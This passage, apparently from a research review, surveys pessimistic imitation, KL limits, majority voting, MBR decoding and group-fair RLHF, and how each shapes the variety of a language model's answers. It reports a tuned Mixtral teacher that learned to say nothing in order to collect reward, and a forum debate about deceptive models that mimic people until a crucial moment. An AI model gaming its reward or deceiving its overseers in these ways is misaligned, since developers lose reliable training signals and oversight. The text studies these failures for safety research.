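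According to another theorem, events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse, so the imitator may fail to do some of the rarer things that the demonstrator would do. Its behavior can therefore be less varied than the demonstrator's while it is still learning.

When Cohen presented the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the main dispute was over the number of questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a bad case with a million equally weighted models, only one of which is right. At each step, a different wrong model disagrees with the rest. Each question then eliminates one model, so the imitator may need almost a million questions. In general, the number could grow in proportion to 1/*w*, and *w* could be astronomically small for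 a realistic model of a person.

Cohen replied that a typical early observation would rule out a large share of the wrong models. If each question eliminated half of them, 20 questions would be enough for a million models. Christiano accepted that progress might be fast at first, but worried about wrong models that predict a person perfectly until a crucial moment. If the right model took 100 more bits to describe than models of this kind, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰ of them to rule out. Cohen expected the right model to be simpler, because a deceptive model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, but they did not settle the question.

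Having people answer the system's questions is expensive. A developer who can't afford it might let the system fill in the missing answers itself, which would bring back the distortion from rescaling and so affect variety.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Pessimistic imitation might also improve the KL penalty, which keeps a tuned model close to a reference model, usually an ordinary predictor of human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a predictor does not guarantee staying close to what people would do.

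They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a copy of it to play a teacher in written conversations, while the original model wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. Instead of a penalty, the researchers set a strict limit on the KL divergence over the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of divergence when one uses natural logarithms.)

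With the limit at 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so the teacher could collect many of these scores before the conversation reached its maximum of 256 tokens. With the limit at 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but could not sustain it as reliably.

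With the limit at 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it at the start, to switch to silence. After a few empty lines, the predictor assigned a high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats lets a model fully adopt a behaviour that, according to the predictor, occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence.

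They then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the model named first in each row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11% | 4% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15% | 29% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% | 14% |

This is strong evidence that reward training can produce extremely dull behaviour under a fairly strict KL limit. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because the judge compared individual conversations, not the range each model could produce. The experiment also used only one reward, which happened to give half marks for an empty reply.

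No agreement rule was involved, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues attribute the result to the predictor not being pessimistic enough. An ideal predictor averages over many models of how people behave. Suppose it has 1,000 equally weighted models of a teacher, and in one of them the teacher stays silent from now on. The average then gives silence a probability of at least one in 1,000, so switching to silence uses at most 6.9 nats, which is within either limit. If the predictor instead used the lowest probability across the models, silence would have a probability of zero, and no finite limit would allow it.

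They prove a general version of this for an idealised predictor. Whenever something new but easy to describe happens, the predictor assigns some probability to people switching to a simple behaviour they have never shown before. A model in training can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward with little KL penalty. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

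### Using the pessimistic imitator as the reference model

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the pessimistic imitator. As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any model within a KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

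This would prevent silence if at least one plausible model of human teachers ruled it out, but it would do less about ordinary blandness. Every plausible model of a teacher will give "Well done!" a fair probability, so the penalty for saying it would remain small. An unusual but helpful remark might have a very low probability under one of the models, which would make its penalty large. Preventing silence this way could therefore encourage ordinary human blandness, unless the model can ask a person for the unusual remark.

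Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not test their proposal, because nobody knew a practical way to approximate the imitator. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step towards one. But where mistakes could be catastrophic, they were reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that it covered all the plausible alternatives.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a language model tuned against a pessimistic imitator. The closest successor is a theoretical paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). It describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which treats a very low reward, −*L*, as possible. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below.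 With *L* at 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −*L* from then on is enough to trigger the handover.

This agent can't run on a real computer either. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks. But that model scores answers and does not involve asking anyone for help.

The agent can also have several mentors. Adding mentors can make more actions available to the agent, unlike adding models of one demonstrator, which can block actions. The agent is guaranteed not to be the first to do something new of a simple, describable kind, but it may do it once any mentor has. Mentors with different styles would therefore widen the agent's range.

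### What asking costs

The pessimistic imitator can leave a system unable to act. If the kept models disagree about everything, at least one of them gives each action a probability of zero, so the imitator does too, and no model can stay within a finite KL limit of it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues would therefore let the tuned model decline to choose and, ideally, ask a person.

Even mild disagreement would interrupt long texts. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.98 for each token, the system has a 13% chance of writing 100 tokens without asking for help. To interrupt less often, it would need to ask about larger units, such as the plan for a paragraph, but models are less likely to agree on these.

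Someone also has to remain available to answer questions, because the chance that the agent asks one may fall towards zero, but new situations can raise it again at any time. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn from them. The chance of starting such a session at each step falls slowly, to 10% by step 1,000 and 1% by step 1,000,000.

Asking only helps if the system asks at the right moments, and language models have struggled to judge when those are. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need for a task and lets them ask for it. Leading models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Often they didn't ask and delivered plausible but wrong work. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved its results,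 including on kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on. The imitator doesn't rely on this kind of judgement, because disagreement between its models triggers the question automatically.

The most basic drawback is that a system that does only what a person might do will struggle to do much better than that person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best an AI system could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. It therefore misses some harmless actions and some results that no mentor could achieve.

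A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI system to do what people can't. Another replied that rewards have limits too, since past rewards don't always show what deserves a reward in a new situation. The first answered that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Readers can likewise enjoy a metaphor they could not have written, so a rule based on what a demonstrator might write could exclude answers that people would like.

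### Being pessimistic only about chosen questions

Cohen has suggested reducing these drawbacks by being pessimistic about only some questions. Cohen's example of a question that needs no pessimism is whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. To apply pessimism to lying, a developer could use many examples of truths and lies to train several models to judge whether a statement is a lie. The system would then assume the worst whenever any plausible model classed its next statement as a lie, and use ordinary averages for everything else.

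In principle, this would not affect a writer's style. A metaphor about a calligrapher is no more dishonest than one about a river, so models of lying would give no grounds for choosing between them. The choice would depend on the ordinary reward.

But the models might not recognise that metaphors are harmless. "Time is a river" is literally false, and a model trained only on plain factual statements could class every metaphor as a lie. Cohen notes that developers can limit pessimism by adding training data showing that certain actions are fine. Here, that data would need to include fiction, jokes and figures of speech as examples of acceptable statements.

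Hedging is harder to avoid. Suppose three models estimate a 1%, 2% and 30% chance that "the bridge opened in 1932" is a lie, but none estimates more than a 2% chance for "the bridge opened last century". A system that uses the highest estimate will prefer the vaguer statement, just as the news summarisers described earlier left out figures. If it could ask a person or look up the date, it could give the exact year.

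How cautious a system should be also depends on what happens if it is wrong. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate computers and robots, recommends weighing the burden of getting more information and whether the system can undo an action. It also warns that an agent that asks for help whenever its confidence drops is no longer autonomous. A writing assistant has little reason to ask before suggesting a metaphor, because the user can reject a bad one.

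## Choosing the answer most like the others

The most common agreement rule uses a single model and no human help. The system draws several answers to the same prompt and returns the most typical one. Unlike consensus sampling, where one dissenting model can block an answer, this rule discards the dissenting answer. It therefore offers no protection against a model whose usual answer is harmful, and developers use it mainly to improve accuracy.

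### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting for problems that a model reasons through step by step. The method, self-consistency, has the model work through a problem 40 times, with enough randomness to vary its reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. It raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

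The method works when right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Correct solutions to a math problem all reach the same number, while mistaken ones can reach different numbers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Most attempts fail, but the most common answer among 40 attempts will almost always be the right one.

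Voting also makes minority views rarer on questions of taste or values. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A majority vote over five answers returns "yes" 68% of the time, rising to 79% with 15 answers and 98% with 101. Preference tuning can concentrate answers just as much, so voting on a tuned model's answers may remove little further variety.

### The highest average similarity

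Voting requires answers that match exactly, which essays and translations rarely do. Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity. From *n* candidates, it returns the one with the highest average similarity to the rest:

score of *y* = average of similarity(*y*, *y′*) over the other candidates *y′*

Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time. Three are near-identical lines about a river, and the fourth is about a calligrapher. Readers would rate each river line 6 out of 10 and the calligrapher line 9.

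| Candidate | River 1 | River 2 | River 3 | Calligrapher | Average similarity | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 6 |
| River 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 6 |
| River 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Calligrapher | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.23 | 9 |

MBR returns the first river line. It doesn't use the readers' ratings, so it would reject the calligrapher line even if readers gave it a perfect 10. It would also reject that line if it were gibberish, which is why the method is useful.

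Machine translation provides early evidence of both effects. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) compared MBR with beam search, the standard way to search for a model's most probable translation. When about 10% of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source text, beam search produced copies about half the time and MBR less than 10% of the time. MBR also less often produced fluent translations unrelated to the source.

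But MBR still overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Müller and Sennrich attribute this to similarity measures that compare surface text. A rare word appears in few of the other candidates, so including it adds little to a translation's similarity score. Drawing a single translation at random reproduced word frequencies most closely but gave the worst translations.

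The length of MBR's translations depended on the similarity measure. For German and French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR's averaged 18.0 with a measure based mostly on how much of a candidate's text appears in the others, which favors short candidates because they contain little that the others lack. They averaged 20.9 with a version based mostly on how much of the others' text the candidate covers. Some of MBR's apparent preference for typical answers therefore comes from the measure.

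### Compromise answers

An answer can also be chosen because it is partly similar to all the others. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The model is instructed to reply with either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement. Two of the six candidates give steps, three are emails, and standard MBR picks the sixth, which mixes the two and ends with the hope that something helps.

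An example with invented numbers shows how a mixed answer can be chosen. Suppose a model gives three emails, two sets of steps and one mixture of the two. Two answers of the same type have a similarity of 0.8, an email and a set of steps have 0.2, and the mixture has 0.55 with every other answer. The mixture is chosen because its average similarity to the other answers is 0.55, compared with 0.51 for each email and 0.39 for each set of steps. Eikema and colleagues propose ignoring weak similarities as one remedy. If similarities below 0.6 count as zero, the averages fall to 0.32 for each email, 0.16 for each set of steps and 0 for the mixture, so an email is chosen instead.

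To see how often other types of answer influence MBR's choice, the researchers built 3,000 sets of candidates that mixed types, such as paragraphs, lists and tables. They then checked whether MBR's choice would also have won among answers of its own type. It would have in only 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another.

The results on real prompts were less consistent. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, ignoring weak similarities raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76% to 90%, or by 11 questions. On the full conversations, the win rate fell from 71% to 70%. Where ignoring weak similarities works, it reduces hedging but doesn't help minority answers get chosen. In the router example, it replaces a muddled compromise with an email, the most common type of answer.

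### Instruction following and creative writing

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found some of MBR's largest gains in creative writing, where it should do badly if the most typical answer were always dull. They drew 30 answers to each prompt from five Llama models and tried several ways of comparing them. The table shows the average change in win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests, relative to always taking the most probable next token.

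| Way of choosing among 30 answers | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MBR with an embedding model | −1.4 |
| MBR with word overlap | +1.3 |
| MBR with BERTScore, which compares words in context | +1.5 |
| Highest score from a judging model | +1.7 |
| MBR with the same judging model | +3.6 |

In the last row, the judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5, using each of the other answers in turn as a reference. An answer can score well without resembling the reference. The calligrapher could win, for example, if the judging model scored it higher for quality than the river lines. This version of MBR measures more than typicality, so its gains in creative writing don't show that typical writing is better.

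When answers are chosen purely by similarity, the benefit depends on the task. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, grouped answers by their embeddings and returned the one nearest the centre of the main group. This improved accuracy over a random choice by up to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 on programming. Choosing the answer farthest from the centre lowered mathematics accuracy by nearly 20 points. News summaries gained only about one point on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

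Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, found a similar gap with three models of two to three billion parameters. Voting by meaning raised mathematics accuracy by 10 to 29 points, but the quality of open-ended answers by at most 0.30 on a ten-point scale. The open-ended answers were already too similar for the choice to matter. For the typical prompt, 97% of the tuned Qwen model's answers fell into one group, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction tuning. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the tuned model gave 64 answers that all opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed.

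Like other measures based on embeddings, these percentages may exaggerate how similar the answers are. The rule would have a larger effect if a developer had first restored some variety. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that developers should expect the rule to suppress minority views where answers really differ.

A higher temperature did not make voting more useful. At a temperature of 1.5, the quality of a single answer fell by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

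### Returning several different answers

A system that shows users more than one answer can keep typical answers without losing the rest, but not by returning the candidates with the highest MBR scores. In the metaphor example, those would be two lines about a river. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024) report in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that this approach often produces near-duplicates, and they propose two alternatives.

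Diverse MBR subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for similarity between the chosen answers. In the example, the system would choose the first river line. It would then add another river line if λ were small, or the calligrapher if λ were large enough.

The other method, *k*-medoids MBR, chooses a set of *k* answers so that every candidate is as close as possible to one of them. When *k* is 2, it picks the first river line to represent all three river lines and the calligrapher to represent itself. When *k* is 1, it is ordinary MBR.

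In translation tests, Diverse MBR produced more varied sets of four than sampling or a diversity-seeking version of beam search, at the same average quality. The best translation in each set was also slightly better than ordinary MBR's. But translations of one sentence can't differ much in meaning, so these tests are weak evidence about contested questions. *k*-medoids MBR could also select a gibberish candidate if it was unlike all the others, because no other candidate would represent it.

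### Correct answers that lose the vote

Even when there is one right answer, the majority can miss it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. Voting therefore discarded a correct answer in about 9% of cases, and in about 12% none of the 16 answers was correct.

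Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most problems. It raises accuracy on a problem when the model's most common answer is right and lowers it when that answer is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, a vote over 101 attempts will be right only 2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, although their average accuracy rose by three to four points.

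A system that draws many answers doesn't have to choose among them by voting. A verifier, meaning any independent check of an answer, could find a correct answer that only a minority of the samples gave. Ma and Zhang tested this by having the model write eight programs to solve each problem. If at least six programs agreed on a different answer from the one that won the vote, the system switched to it. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Having the same model reason through the problem eight more times almost never changed the result.

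Reward models are less dependable. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing among eight attempts at each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The attempts came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with or without extended reasoning.

| Method | With extended reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 35.7% | 10.0% |
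| Majority vote | 45.9% | 15.4% |
| Highest score from a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.4% | 18.6% |
| Trained aggregator | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| At least one of eight attempts correct | 61.4% | 24.5% |

The reward model beat the vote only when the attempts were weak. The best method was an aggregator, a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to read all eight attempts and write a final solution. Its training data included many problems on which the majority answer was wrong. The aggregator beat voting by the most when the attempts disagreed most.

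Reward scores and voting can also be combined. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, repeatedly drew subsets of a model's answers, noted the highest-scoring answer in each, and returned the one that won most often. In 25 of 30 tests, this beat taking the single highest-scoring answer, which suggests agreement can filter out a reward model's occasional mistakes.

None of this helps the calligrapher much. No program can show that one metaphor is better than another, and a reward model trained on human ratings may have the same typicality bias as the raters. An unusual metaphor might do better if a model judged the answers by comparing them directly, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

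### Training on the majority's answer

A verifier can only choose a minority answer if the model still produces it, and training on votes can make such answers rarer. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, studied TTRL, a method that rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers. On problems from AIME 2024, this training raised a four-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 12.1%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.4% to 23.2%.

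*JURY-RL* (2026) traces the loss of variety to how a common training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers agree, each of the 15 gets a rescaled reward of only +0.26, while the other answer gets −3.87. The penalty for disagreeing is largest when the answers are nearly unanimous, whether or not the majority is right. The paper proposes using the vote to select a candidate answer and a proof checker to determine whether it is correct.

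Zhou and colleagues kept the vote but added a reward for novelty, along with two other changes that preserve variety. Their model solved 20.7% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 47.6% at least once in 16 attempts. In a version they trained on a different set of problems, removing only the novelty reward lowered the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 43.2% to 27.0%.

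In this method, novelty can never outweigh agreement with the majority. An answer that matches the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on how unusual its reasoning is, and a valid answer that doesn't match earns between −1 and −0.5. The model therefore learns to reach the majority's answer through different kinds of reasoning.

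## Answers that a minority prefers

An answer to a mathematics problem is usually wrong if most attempts produce a different one. But on a question of taste or values, an answer that most people reject may be what the rest want. Whether an agreement rule should withhold such an answer depends on what the ensemble's members represent.

The reward models may all estimate the same standard, like the ten identically trained ones in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Two conflicting scores then can't both be right, so a low score is a reason to doubt a high one. But a developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of people. If teenagers like a joke and their parents don't, both scores can be correct, and the lower one isn't evidence against the higher.

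### Three answers and two groups

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. Both groups value a compromise, C, at 0.45.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average over everyone | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A system that maximises the average gives A every time, and A is worth nothing to the minority. A system that scores each answer by its lowest value gives C every time, although each group has an answer it likes more than twice as much as C.

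A developer can instead take the minimum after averaging. The developer averages the value each group gets across all the model's answers, then trains the model to raise the lower average. If the model gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the majority gets *p* on average and the minority gets 1 − *p*. The lower of these is highest when *p* is 0.5, which gives each group 0.5. Always answering C would give each group only 0.45, so the best choice is an even mix of A and B. C would be the best choice only if both groups valued it at more than 0.5.

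The adversary from the section on reward ensembles helps explain the difference. When the rule takes a minimum for each answer, the adversary can choose new weights each time and put all the weight on the group that dislikes that answer. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximising the worst-off group's average is the same as facing an adversary who chooses one set of weights for the whole model. Here, the most damaging choice is equal weights, which give A and B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.45.

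A KL penalty makes these results less extreme. The table shows the best solutions when β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer a third of the time.

| Rule | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 74% | 10% | 16% | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Lowest value of each answer | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
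| Worst-off group's average | 38% | 38% | 23% | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

So one minimum produces almost only compromise answers, while the other produces more variety than the plain average does. The drawback of that variety is that half of the A and B answers go to people who see no value in them.

Protecting the worst-off group doesn't guarantee variety on every prompt. Scores are averaged over prompts as well as answers, so without a KL penalty a model could always give A on half of the prompts and B on the rest. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the minority's reward model doubled all its scores, the best mix would be two-thirds A, because the minority would seem well off with fewer B answers.

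Other methods that allow a mix of answers may still choose only one. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which are mixes of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. In the example, 60% of people prefer A to either rival, so the maximal lottery always gives A. A maximal lottery includes several answers when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

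### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off-group rule to training language models. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, and refits each reward model to its own raters. It repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups stabilize. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model on that group's reward.

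They also prove that a model trained on one pooled reward must serve some group worse than a model made for that group would. The shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment. A short, positive review is like an answer C that both groups value at nearly 1.

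A larger test with the model Tulu2-7B used groups with opposite wishes. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results by comparing answers to 50 prompts with the original model's answers. Each cell of the table gives the first-named group's win rate, then the second group's. In the 10-to-1 column, the first-named group was the majority.

| Wishes of the two groups | Single reward, 10-to-1 split | Single reward, even split | MaxMin-RLHF |
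|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to a schoolchild / clear only to a PhD student | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single reward learned from the 10-to-1 split, and the majority's also rose slightly. But its reward models appear to have learned from evenly split groups, so a single reward learned from an even split is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the second group gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, a gain of two or three points is one or two prompts.

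The two MaxMin-RLHF win rates in the first row add up to 117.5%. If both cover the same prompts, both groups must have preferred the model's answer to the original on at least a sixth of them, so some of the improvement came from answers that suited both groups better. This is possible even when the groups have opposite wishes. On the remaining prompts, the model may have alternated between styles or settled on a middle one, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test which.

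### Small groups and weak reward models

Taking the minimum reward across groups protects a group only if its reward model is accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results got worse as its share fell, and with MaxMin-RLHF it came close to parity only when its share reached about 20%. When a group supplies few comparisons, the method maximises a poor estimate of what that group wants.

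Their remedy assumes that groups share some tastes. Ratings from all groups train one shared layer of features, and each group's own ratings determine how much weight those features get for that group. For example, the model can learn to recognize a clear answer from everyone's data, and it needs a minority's own data only to learn how much that minority values clarity. In tests of sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

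Conflicting tastes can make a reward model serve groups badly even when the groups are the same size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, which is worse than chance, while separate reward models predicted 67.9%. Accuracy rose by 28 and 33 points for the two groups that the paper calls minorities and by 7 points for the one it calls the majority, despite their equal size. The researchers trained only reward models, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

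The reference model can also favour the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning tends to teach a model the majority's habits, and that the KL penalty then holds later training close to them. Its method uses separate reference models for majority and minority users. Unlike training on the overall average, the worst-off-group rule can in principle correct for a moderately biased reference model by giving the neglected group more weight.

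Some recent work instead lets a majority of objectives temporarily override a dissenting one. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that training methods which refuse to make any objective worse can get stuck in a "conservative compromise". Its method largely ignores a loss on one objective if the others gain enough. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method averaged 7.49 out of 10 from a judging model, compared with 7.03 for a method that avoids such conflicts. These objectives are qualities of an answer, and a temporary loss of helpfulness wrongs nobody. But if the objectives stood for groups of people, the same rule would largely ignore a minority's losses whenever the majority gained enough.

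### Giving each group its own answers

A single model doesn't have to give everyone the same mix. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts a description of the user's group into the prompt and, during training, gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. (The paper abbreviates its method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name in the previous section.) The minimum here applies to how well the model learns each group's preferences, so different groups can get different answers.

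The researchers tested this on survey questions that people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. Egypt and Japan apparently started worst even though they had more data than India or China, so a lack of data doesn't explain their position.

But the training data treated the most popular option in each country as the right answer and a random alternative as the wrong one. An opinion that 40% of Japanese respondents held could count only as a wrong answer for Japan. This keeps one country's views from overriding another's, but it exposes minorities within each country to having the majority's view amplified over theirs. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance,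 and they offer a setting that balances that protection against average performance.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for every named group at once, even when groups overlap. A user might be a student, a Catholic and a night-shift worker, and there would soon be too little data to train a separate model for each combination. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after one comparison from that user. With enough users, no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular than GLHF's answers, on average, within any of the groups.

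They measure what a group loses by its distortion, which is the value of the group's best fixed mix divided by the value of what the group actually gets. In the limit of unlimited data, distortion is at most

(*s*/2) × (e^*s* + 1) / (e^*s* − 1)

where *s* measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.31 when *s* is 2 and 2.53 when *s* is 5. It rises because people who always pick their favourite, however slight their preference, reveal nothing about how much they care. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

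Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. Under GLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that seeks a maximal lottery for the whole population. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text. The guarantee also covers only groups the developer has named and can recognise, and the number of comparisons needed grows as the smallest group shrinks.

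In the three-answer example, serving the groups separately gives everyone an answer worth 1, which no shared mix can do. The population then receives an effective number of 1.96 answers, though each person gets the same answer every time they ask. Measuring diversity by repeatedly sampling one user's account would therefore miss this variety.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would go further and adapt models to individuals. Gârbacea argues that pooling preferences leads to "preference mediocrity", meaning answers that suit nearly everyone poorly. That description fits answer C better than answer A. Averaging people's scores doesn't average the answers, and in the example, averaging gives 60% of people exactly what they want. A mediocre answer wins when the rule penalizes disagreement, or when the compromise scores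 well enough with everyone to have the highest average.

### When disagreement between people looks like uncertainty

Pessimism can suppress minority-preferred answers when a developer treats disagreement between people as a sign that the reward model might be wrong. Suppose a share *p* of people value an answer at 1 and the rest value it at 0. The average score is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A variance penalty with λ at 1 gives

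*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

An answer that 60% of people love then scores 0.36, one that 40% love scores 0.16, and one that 10% love scores 0.01. In the three-answer example, C overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.625. The developer knows exactly what each group thinks, so there is no uncertainty here.

Hahami and colleagues warn that a variance penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that more data reduces. Collecting more ratings won't make people agree about whether a joke is funny.

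An ordinary ensemble mostly avoids penalizing an answer because raters disagree about it, since members that learn from the same raters give similar scores even when those raters disagree. The risk is greater when each member learns from different people, or when the developer adds the raters' disagreement to the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does the latter for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It measures disagreement within an ensemble and among human annotators, and lowers an action's score for both. It assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong when there is more disagreement, which is reasonable if annotators are estimating whether a bridge is safe, but much less so if they are saying which poem they like.

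*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model to predict both an average score and a spread, using data in which several people rated each comparison. A developer could use the spread to find questions that deserve more than one answer. Subtracting the spread from the average score would instead push the model away from answers with a wide spread.

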